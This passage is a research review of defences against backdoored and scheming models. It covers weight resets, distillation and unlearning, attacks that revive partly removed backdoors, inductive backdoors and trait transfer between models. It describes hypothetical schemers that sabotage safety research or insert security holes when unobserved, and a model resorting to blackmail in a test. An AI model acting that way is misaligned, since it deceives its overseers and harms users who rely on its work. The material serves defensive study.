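This is a strong result, but the defender has to know what kind of hidden behavior to look for. The search would not find the trigger that makes a model insert security holes into code. The search also builds on a technique for finding strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so finding a string that works doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

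The search may succeed partly because it doesn't need the exact trigger. In a Llama 2 model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked 70% of the time, "Magic" alone 36% and "gic" 32%. Some of this may be a general weakening of refusals, since the attacker had trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues also found that adding the trigger to a harmful request shifted the model's middle-layer activity toward its activity on harmless requests. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse the model's ordinary way of handling harmless requests, which is another reason to doubt that it sits in neurons that otherwise show little activity.

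### Resetting part of the network

A defender can replace a random selection of weights throughout the network without trying to find the backdoor's neurons. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) copied the suspect image classifier, gave some of the copy's weights new random values, and trained the copy to match the suspect's output probabilities on clean images. The suspect is the teacher, as in relearning, but the student starts with about 80% of the suspect's weights.

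Without the reset, this procedure would do nothing, because an exact copy already matches its teacher on every image. The reset damages both the ordinary behavior and the backdoor, but clean images reveal errors only in the ordinary behavior. Distillation on clean images therefore repairs that behavior and provides little training signal to restore the link between the trigger and the attacker's category. Clean data hardly affect a backdoor, which makes fine-tuning a weak defense but helps here because the reset has already damaged the backdoor.

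Pang and colleagues generally reset a larger share of the weights in later layers: 1% in the first layer and the next two blocks of layers, then 3%, 9% and 27% in successive pairs of blocks, and 10% in the final layer. Early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that all later layers depend on. When the researchers reset these early layers heavily, the network could no longer separate clean images by category, but the trigger still led to the attacker's category. Resetting late layers kept the clean categories separate and partly disrupted the backdoor.

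A defender has little need to tune the exact percentages, however. Resetting the same share of every layer left an average attack success rate of 3.9%, compared with 3.7% for the graded version, and accuracy was almost the same. Only the reverse order, with most of the reset in early layers, was clearly worse, lowering accuracy by a further 5 points.

Pang and colleagues compared their method with others on six backdoors. All methods had 2,500 clean images, but only the others had the correct labels. These are average attack success rates and accuracies, in percent:

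| Treatment | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Traffic signs, attack success | Traffic signs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.3 | 92.0 | 54.9 | 99.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.6 | 92.3 | 51.8 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.6 | 90.1 | 16.3 | 95.8 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.3 | 91.8 | 31.8 | 99.8 |
| Reset and distillation | 3.7 | 91.6 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

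The images need no labels because the student learns from the suspect model's outputs. They don't have to belong to the suspect model's categories either, because the student can also learn from the small probabilities that the suspect model gives to wrong categories. With 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, most of them not in CIFAR-10, the cleaned CIFAR-10 classifiers were still 91.1% accurate, and the average attack success rate was 15.3%.

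Despite that average, a trigger made of faint random noise still worked 61.8% of the time after cleaning with the Tiny-ImageNet images. When the researchers used traffic signs to clean the CIFAR-10 classifiers, a trigger that slightly warps the image worked 83.9% of the time, and accuracy fell to 82.6%. A larger and more varied set of 20,000 photographs brought the average down to 9.7%. But for three subtle triggers, adding more unrelated photographs sometimes made the backdoor stronger, perhaps because some contain light noise that resembles those triggers.

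The teacher's small probabilities were not the main cause of these failures. When the labels gave only the teacher's most likely category, the noise trigger worked 69.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the full probabilities. On CIFAR-10 images, this change lowered the average attack success rate from 3.7% to 2.8% and accuracy by about 1 point. The sampling argument doesn't apply to either version, because the student inherits most of the suspect's weights and possibly part of the backdoor.

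Dunnett and colleagues left this method out of their evaluation because a fair test would have needed several sets of unrelated images. The good results therefore come from the method's developers, and the evaluation found that most defenses do worse outside the settings their developers tested.

### Backdoors that come back

Image classifiers, like some of the sleeper agents, can regain their backdoors after treatment. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated backdoored image classifiers with five defenses until the triggers rarely worked. They then trained each network for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as the attacker had used, which means fewer than 25 for an attacker who had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

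The backdoor returned quickly after all five defenses. Recovery averaged about 82% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 85% after FST, a method that resets the final layer and then fine-tunes the whole network. The five also included FT-SAM, one of the two best methods in the 2024 evaluation. Clean networks given the same training did not learn the backdoor, which suggests that the few triggered examples restored the old backdoor rather than planting a new one.

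One treatment that did last was training the suspect on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The average attack success rate was 1.3% after treatment and 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. This treatment requires knowing the trigger, but it shows that a treated network can be as resistant as a clean one.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each treated network, W, with those of the original backdoored network, W₀:

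W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W

The mixture is the treated network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. After the ordinary defenses, the trigger worked more than 20% of the time in mixtures that were a little over half backdoored. After the treatment that used the real trigger, it hardly worked until the mixture was over 80% backdoored. The ordinary defenses seem to stop changing the network as soon as the trigger fails, while a little training can still restore the backdoor.

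The researchers then designed a defense that reconstructs an approximate trigger, adds it to correctly labeled images, and trains the network on them. It computes each training step for a network slightly closer to the backdoored one, where the backdoor is stronger, so the step counteracts it more strongly. On CIFAR-10, in one network design, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this defense and 4.6% after retraining on triggered images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points, though on Tiny-ImageNet it fell by 5. The defender must be able to reconstruct something like the trigger, so this defense requires the search that the methods in this section were meant to avoid.

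An attacker can exploit what remains of a backdoor without retraining the defender's network. Min and colleagues also trained a generator of faint patterns to add to images containing the trigger, which made a treated network behave as if someone had retrained it. The patterns raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean networks. Patterns made for one defense worked 32% of the time against networks treated with another, so an attacker who doesn't know which defense was used still has some chance of success.

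### Why a new network forgets better

A study of unlearning, the removal of an unwanted ability from a language model, gives the clearest evidence that the old weights are the problem. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and aimed to remove its Korean. They also trained an "oracle" on the English text alone to represent the ideal result, a model that never learned Korean.

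The researchers first trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a second, randomly initialized student to match the same oracle. The outputs of all three models now showed equally little ability in Korean. The researchers then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates, and recorded each model's fastest progress. The formerly bilingual model regained its Korean quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

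A second experiment gave the same result. The goal was to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that could also add and subtract. After the model had learned to imitate an oracle that had never seen either operation, it still relearned them much faster than the oracle learned them. Training a network to match a clean model's outputs, even almost perfectly, therefore doesn't remove the unwanted skills from inside it.

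In practice there is no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One such method trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when it sees the unwanted material. In the arithmetic model, this lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Like other unlearning methods, it mostly hides the ability, and further training soon brings it back. But when the researchers distilled the treated model into a student with random starting weights, the student regained the ability far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

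The student's resistance still depends on the quality of the teacher. Another unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 7% accuracy on the unwanted skills and only 62% on the others. The student distilled from that model was less resistant, though still more resistant than its teacher.

### Adding noise instead of starting over

The students in these experiments trained for as many steps as the original models, which makes the method very expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version, in which the student is a damaged copy of the treated model. If θ stands for the treated model's weights and N for a fresh set of random starting weights, the student starts from

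θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. With α = 0 the student is the treated model itself, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Distillation then continues until the student reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on the abilities it should keep, or until it has gone through all the training data once.

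On the resistance scale, 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as a model trained without the unwanted data. More damage gave more resistance but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit appeared only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

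Results depended much more on the fraction of the old weights that remained than on the strength of the noise. Shrinking all the weights without adding noise also worked. This fits the idea that the damage helps by weakening old structure throughout the network, so that distillation has to replace it.

The results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks from an existing model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. With α = 0.25 and no noise, the treated models relearned this knowledge more slowly, but they scored about 5% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. A developer with more data and computing power might do better.

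### From abilities to backdoors

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which ability they wanted to remove. They had examples of Korean, so they could first train the teacher to hide its ability in the language. The distillation data also contained Korean, so the student learned to copy the teacher's failures. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't first train the teacher to suppress the hidden behavior, and can't deliberately include the trigger in the distillation data.

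For a backdoor, the first step may be unnecessary, because an untreated suspect already behaves on inputs without the trigger much as if the backdoor had been trained away. If the transfer set doesn't contain the trigger, the suspect can serve as the teacher directly, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments. But if triggered prompts do get into the set, the suspect's outputs on them will exhibit the backdoor, and the student will be trained on those outputs. The teacher that had unlearned Korean did not pose this risk, because its outputs on Korean text reflected the unlearning.

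Slow recovery is also less meaningful for a backdoor than for a language such as Korean. A model needs a great deal of text to learn Korean, but it can learn a simple backdoor from very little data. For some of Sumit and colleagues' students, 150 examples were enough. Starting from new weights can't protect a model against someone who plants the backdoor again, but it can prevent the backdoor from returning during later training unrelated to the trigger. Backdoors returned this way in some of the sleeper agents after they learned to talk like pirates.

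No one knows how much noise a backdoor in a language model can survive. Moderate damage had little effect in the arithmetic experiments, so it may not remove a backdoor either. A damaged copy also shares part of its starting weights with its teacher, so some subliminal learning is still possible.

Light noise can leave part of the backdoor in the student's weights. More noise can also add risk, because a badly damaged student needs more of the suspect's answers to recover, and each extra query is another chance for the trigger to appear. A student that already has general training from a trusted source largely avoids this tradeoff.

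## Hidden goals that arise in ordinary training

In the backdoor experiments, a person chose the hidden behavior and trained the model to show it. A model could also acquire a hidden goal that nobody intended. Developers reward a model for behaving well during training, but a model with a hidden goal could earn the same reward by behaving well whenever its situation looked like training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term deceptive alignment for this possibility, which researchers also call scheming. For example, a scheming coding assistant might write secure code when it predicts that someone will check it, and add a security hole when it predicts that nobody will.

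ARC compares such a model to one with a backdoor:

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Clean function | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored model | A model that behaves well unless it sees signs that training is over |
| Trigger | Those signs |

The main difference from a planted backdoor is that the bad behavior comes from ordinary training rather than an attacker, so the theory has to treat the training process as the attacker. This makes it hard to decide what restrictions to place on the attacker. An unrestricted attacker always defeats the defender, but any particular restriction, such as requiring a random trigger, may not hold for real training.

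### How rare the bad behavior would be

ARC's theorem requires the disagreement rate ε to be small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that ordinary training probably ensures this, because d is similar to the number of parameters and developers usually train larger models on more data. With that much data, the bad behavior would appear often during training if ε were large compared with 1/d, and training would remove it.

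Suppose a model has a billion parameters, d is also a billion, and the developers train the model on 20 examples per parameter, or 2 × 10¹⁰ in total. If ε were 10⁻⁸, the bad behavior would appear about 200 times, and training would penalize it each time. For it to appear less than once on average, ε has to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so dε is below 0.05. A dε of 0.05 is still too large for the theorem to guarantee anything, because its proof allows a failure rate of up to 15dε, or 75%, which is worse than a coin flip. With 2,000 examples per parameter, the maximum failure rate falls to 0.75%. The argument is therefore stronger for models trained on a lot of data for their size.

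It also assumes that training penalizes the bad behavior whenever it appears. A model that sabotages its work too subtly for anyone to notice could do so often and still earn full reward, so ε may not be small.

ε refers to inputs like those in training, but after release almost every input might contain signs that training is over. A defender distilling such a model should therefore use prompts that look like those in training, where the suspect behaves well. Prompts from real use, a natural choice against an ordinary backdoor, might contain the trigger.

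Researchers also disagree about whether rare misbehavior is the main danger. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks there is about a 90% chance that current AI systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but that misbehavior on the tiny remainder could carry more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have bad goals. Such a system can still have a low ε, since a scheming model can have the same goal all the time and rarely act on it. But a goal that is always present has more chances to slightly affect ordinary answers, and a student can learn from these small effects.

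### Where the analogy breaks down

ARC doubts that its defenses would work against deceptive alignment, even if ε is small enough. One reason is that the trigger isn't random. A scheming model decides when to misbehave by reasoning carefully about its situation, so it may misbehave in exactly the situations where a student would predict the right behavior poorly. The low failure rate in ARC's theorem doesn't apply to those situations. The simpler sampling argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on a random trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will act correctly in those situations.

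ARC's other reason is more damaging to relearning. Ordinary training produced the hidden goal without any attacker, so training a student may produce one again, even if the student inherits nothing from the suspect's hidden goal. The sampling argument shows only that the student turns out as it would have with a clean teacher, which doesn't help much if students of clean teachers also tend to become schemers.

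The same problem may affect other defenses that push a model toward a more typical function, such as drawing a random function from those close to the suspect model. Planning toward a goal works for many tasks, and ARC worries that many ways of favoring simple or general solutions would also favor a scheming model.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits of the cryptographic results, but people understand trained networks so poorly that their workings may be hidden in practice. ARC points out that a developer, unlike someone who downloads a model, can see the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key can easily tell the backdoored function from the original. Knowing how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

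ARC also suggests changing the game to fit deceptive alignment better. For example, the attacker could choose any trigger with a property that takes a lot of resources to check. This would resemble a model that waits for evidence its developers lacked the resources to fake during training. In another version, the defender could see the attacker's computations, much as a developer can watch a training run.

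### Greenblatt's case for distillation

Whether a student develops hidden goals in training, as the suspect may have, depends on how its training differs from the suspect's. Ryan Greenblatt argued for distillation based on these differences in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (June 2025). In his scenario, the defender has a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The student is about as large but starts out much weaker, and the defender is confident that it isn't seriously misaligned. The student learns from text that the suspect writes while carrying out tasks.

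The main advantage is that the defender can choose this text. Developers who train a capable model for the first time have to use whatever data improves it most, even if some of it also teaches bad habits. Once the model exists, it can show its abilities on almost any task, so the defender can pick safer tasks and discard suspicious answers.

Greenblatt's example is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The suspect model might have cheated often during reinforcement learning and become a schemer as a result. Its developers may have been unable to exclude the cheating from training, because many attempts that involved some cheating also taught useful skills. Reinforcement learning would also have taught the model to get past any imperfect filter for cheating.

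A defender can fine-tune the suspect to stop cheating on a limited set of tasks. The suspect may still scheme, but its work on those tasks will be mostly honest. The defender then filters out the remaining cheating and trains a student model on the rest. If the scheming arose only because training rewarded cheating, the student should not develop it.

Distillation also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, because a student can copy good solutions that the original model had to discover by trial and error. Greenblatt therefore expects that developers can distill what a model learned from reinforcement learning back into its base model with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The base model has only learned to predict text, and Greenblatt thinks it is safe to assume that today's base models have no coherent hidden goals. Because the procedure takes so little compute, a defender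 could repeat it many times to improve it, given some way to tell whether it was working. However, the risk of subliminal learning is higher because the teacher and student share their starting weights.

Distilling everything a model knows, including what it learned from predicting text, would save less computation. Greenblatt was unsure whether distillation from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computation. Distillation would also become harder if future models did much of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, because less of the suspect's reasoning would be available to train the student.

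### An imitator of many agents

Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student won't become a single coherent agent, even if the suspect is one. Many agents with different goals would give the same answers to harmless tasks, so a student that learns to predict these answers might act like different agents on different occasions.

Some of the imitated agents might be schemers, but they wouldn't all follow the same plan, and the ones with worse plans would be easier to catch. An imitated schemer also couldn't control the student's internal activity or how the student generalizes from further training, though the original schemer might be able to do both.

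If this is right, a little more training might remove the imitation. The defender could train the student to imitate people or a weaker trusted model, then restore its full ability with a small amount of reinforcement learning. To keep the two kinds of behavior apart, the defender could put the label "Potentially misaligned AI:" before the suspect's text and "Fully aligned AI:" before the trusted text, then use only the second label during reinforcement learning.

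This could go wrong in two obvious ways. Reinforcement learning rewards ability, so the student might learn to act like the schemer, the most capable agent it knows how to imitate. The student might also learn to predict the suspect so precisely that it reproduces even the suspect's rare misbehavior. Greenblatt considers distillation "mildly to moderately promising" as a safety method overall, and says its effectiveness is hard to judge by reasoning alone.

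### Bad examples that nobody notices

Distillation can fail because some of the suspect's bad behavior gets through the filter. For example, the student may need to learn from the suspect's AI safety research, which a scheming suspect could sabotage in ways reviewers miss. The suspect could also pass on its goal through harmless-looking word choices. Greenblatt imagines several layers of checking, from a lightweight AI filter to human judgment, but someone must still recognize the problem.

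Testing a batch of data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor, as happened with the number lists from a German-speaking teacher. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found the same with examples of reward hacking, whose prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before training. Adding clean examples with ordinary prompts, so that only 20% of the data involved cheating, created a backdoor triggered by the grading-script instruction. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 16% on prompts with the same instruction but didn't change on ordinary prompts.

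Greenblatt suggests asking the student about the data while it trains. At the beginning, the student isn't a schemer but may be too weak to recognize subtle sabotage. By the end, it understands the sabotage well enough to imitate it, but may lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and would still answer honestly. The defender could try to lengthen this period by leaving the most suspicious examples until last. Training the student to be honest and asking the questions in a format very different from the suspect's text might also help.

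This would be most useful if the student pointed out examples that people could then recognize as bad. Without them, a skeptic would have to accept a complicated argument about what the student knew and when.

### A hidden goal rebuilt from harmless examples

Distillation could also fail when every example is harmless. The suspect's answers contain a lot of information about how it works, so training a new model on them might reproduce the suspect's internal structure, including the hidden goal.

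Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that harmless examples can create a harmful trigger. They trained a language model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the film's sequels, in which the killer robot becomes a protector. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer's goals. The training data contained neither this trigger nor the bad behavior. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the behavior from a pattern.

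In another experiment, researchers wrote 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a love of Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and could apply to many people, but a model trained on all of them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that examines one example at a time would find nothing to remove.

These results make Greenblatt's second failure plausible but don't show that it would happen in distillation. The model had already learned about the Terminator and Hitler in its general training, and the researchers chose examples that pointed to those characters. A varied transfer set might not point to any one character so clearly. But most language models are trained on many stories about machines that only pretend to obey, so a student could in principle associate a very capable, obedient AI with that kind of character.

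An inductive backdoor doesn't contradict the sampling argument. If a clean teacher would have written exactly the same text, its student would develop the same backdoor, so the student would be dangerous even without the suspect's influence.

### Evidence from traits that nobody planted

Some researchers have recently run experiments on unwanted traits that arose when companies trained real models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied Google's Gemini after fine-tuning on answers from a teacher model. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. To find the source of these traits, they compared its training with that of Olmo, an open model.

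The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher. Each of these two traits disappeared when another model's answers replaced the teacher's on a small set of prompts, but not when those prompts were simply left out. Apparently the rest of the teacher's answers were enough to pass on the trait, while the other model's answers counteracted it. If this holds more widely, adding trusted answers could work better than filtering, much as off-model fine-tuning does against planted backdoors. The negative emotions depended less on the teacher.

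Filtering was also weak in a study by Conmy, described in *GhostBusters* by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another, and distillation could still transfer a trait after filtering had removed the examples that obviously showed it.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the company CTGT, found no such transfer of censorship. The teacher was the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on topics sensitive in China than on comparable topics. Students trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from.

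The difference may come from the training data, since answers to financial problems rarely reflect a model's political leanings. The experiment may also be a weak test of whether distillation can transfer ability without censorship. A student trained on its own model's outputs did just as well at financial reasoning, so the Chinese teacher may have taught the student little that it couldn't already do.

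An experiment on motivated reasoning comes closer to Greenblatt's second failure. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a Qwen teacher that had been trained to prefer gambles and sometimes made up reasons to break a rule against them. Students from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families learned the habit from the teacher's reasoning and answers. Qwen students could learn to make excuses for breaking a rule even from a dataset in which no answer broke one, because it contained only dilemmas where the rules allowed both options.

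Greenblatt's plan to copy skills from reinforcement learning into a cleaner model may therefore also copy a bad way of reasoning. But here the teacher's preference for gambles could appear openly in its choices, and the student's training data included the teacher's reasoning. A schemer would try to keep both the preference and the reasoning out of the transfer set.

All these traits also show up fairly often, which is how researchers noticed them, so they are better evidence about broad tendencies than about a goal that a model acts on once in a billion inputs.

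### A bias toward scheming

Greenblatt considers one failure almost hopeless, a bias in training itself toward producing schemers. Whatever the data, training may tend to produce a schemer whenever it produces a very capable model that appears to perform well. A cleaner transfer set would then make no difference, because the student would become a schemer at about the time it became as capable as its teacher.

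Experiments with planted backdoors can't test for such a bias. A backdoor like "tq" exists only because someone added examples of it to the training data, so a student trained without those examples has nothing to learn it from. But if scheming is an easy solution that training reaches without such examples, relearning could remove every planted backdoor and still fail to remove scheming.

### Using the student as evidence

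A student that inherits a hidden goal might still be useful to the defender. Pan and others at Redwood Research explored this idea in two 2026 posts, *Incriminating misaligned AI models via distillation* (May) and *The distillation double bind* (June). They argue that if distillation passes on a capable schemer's misalignment, the student may be easier to incriminate than its teacher, which may be too careful for any test to catch. If the misalignment doesn't transfer, the student may be a capable and harmless replacement.

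A distilled student can reveal its teacher's hidden goal only if it inherits the goal but less of the teacher's skill at hiding it. A student meant to replace the teacher has to inherit its abilities without the goal. According to *Researchers Discuss the Dilemma of Distilling Misaligned AI Models*, a news summary of a post on the subject, abilities may pass to the student faster than misalignment does, so a defender could stop distillation early and keep much of the ability with less of the misalignment. However, according to the post, a misaligned teacher might shape the data to pass on its misalignment faster.

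A defender can't always tell whether distillation has removed a hidden goal, because a student that passes every test may have inherited both the goal and the skill to hide it. A weak student is more likely to reveal an inherited goal, but only a strong student can replace the teacher, and it may hide the goal just as well as the teacher did.

A student that misbehaves is more informative about its teacher, provided that students of well-behaved teachers rarely misbehave. Redwood Research told a reader who raised this question that it thinks an aligned teacher is unlikely to produce a misaligned student. SebastianP, one of the researchers working on the idea, suggests checking this by training other students on trusted data from a different model. The test would look for blatant signs of misalignment, such as a student advocating killing all humans, because milder faults could easily arise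 by accident.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned. A misaligned teacher produces a visibly misaligned student 30% of the time, and an aligned teacher does so 1% of the time. If the student turns out misaligned, the probability that the teacher is too rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

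If the student behaves well, the probability falls only from 10% to about 7%. So under these assumptions, one student that behaves badly is strong evidence against the teacher, much stronger than one well-behaved student is in its favor.

Repeating the test can weaken the evidence if the defender checks only whether any student is misaligned. With ten independent students, an aligned teacher would produce at least one misaligned student about 10% of the time, so finding at least one would raise the probability that the teacher is misaligned to only about 53%. Three misaligned students out of ten would be much stronger evidence than one.

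Researchers have had difficulty transferring misalignment from teacher to student so far. SebastianP reports that subliminal learning is hard to produce across different models. The researchers also tried describing the training conversations to the student as misaligned so that it would pick up more of the teacher's misalignment, but this didn't work. As long as known misalignment often fails to transfer, a well-behaved student is weak evidence that its teacher is safe.

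It is also unclear what a company would do with a positive result. SebastianP thinks that "we trained a different model to imitate it and it became evil" is a moderately convincing argument to laypeople, although subliminal learning complicates it, and doubts that it would persuade a lab's leaders. The student might show which tests would catch the teacher or what kind of goal the teacher has, but SebastianP considers the first hard and the second very unlikely. The more realistic benefit is that safety researchers would take the warning seriously. They could stop trusting safety research done by the suspect model, tighten the controls on it, and put more effort into catching it misbehaving.
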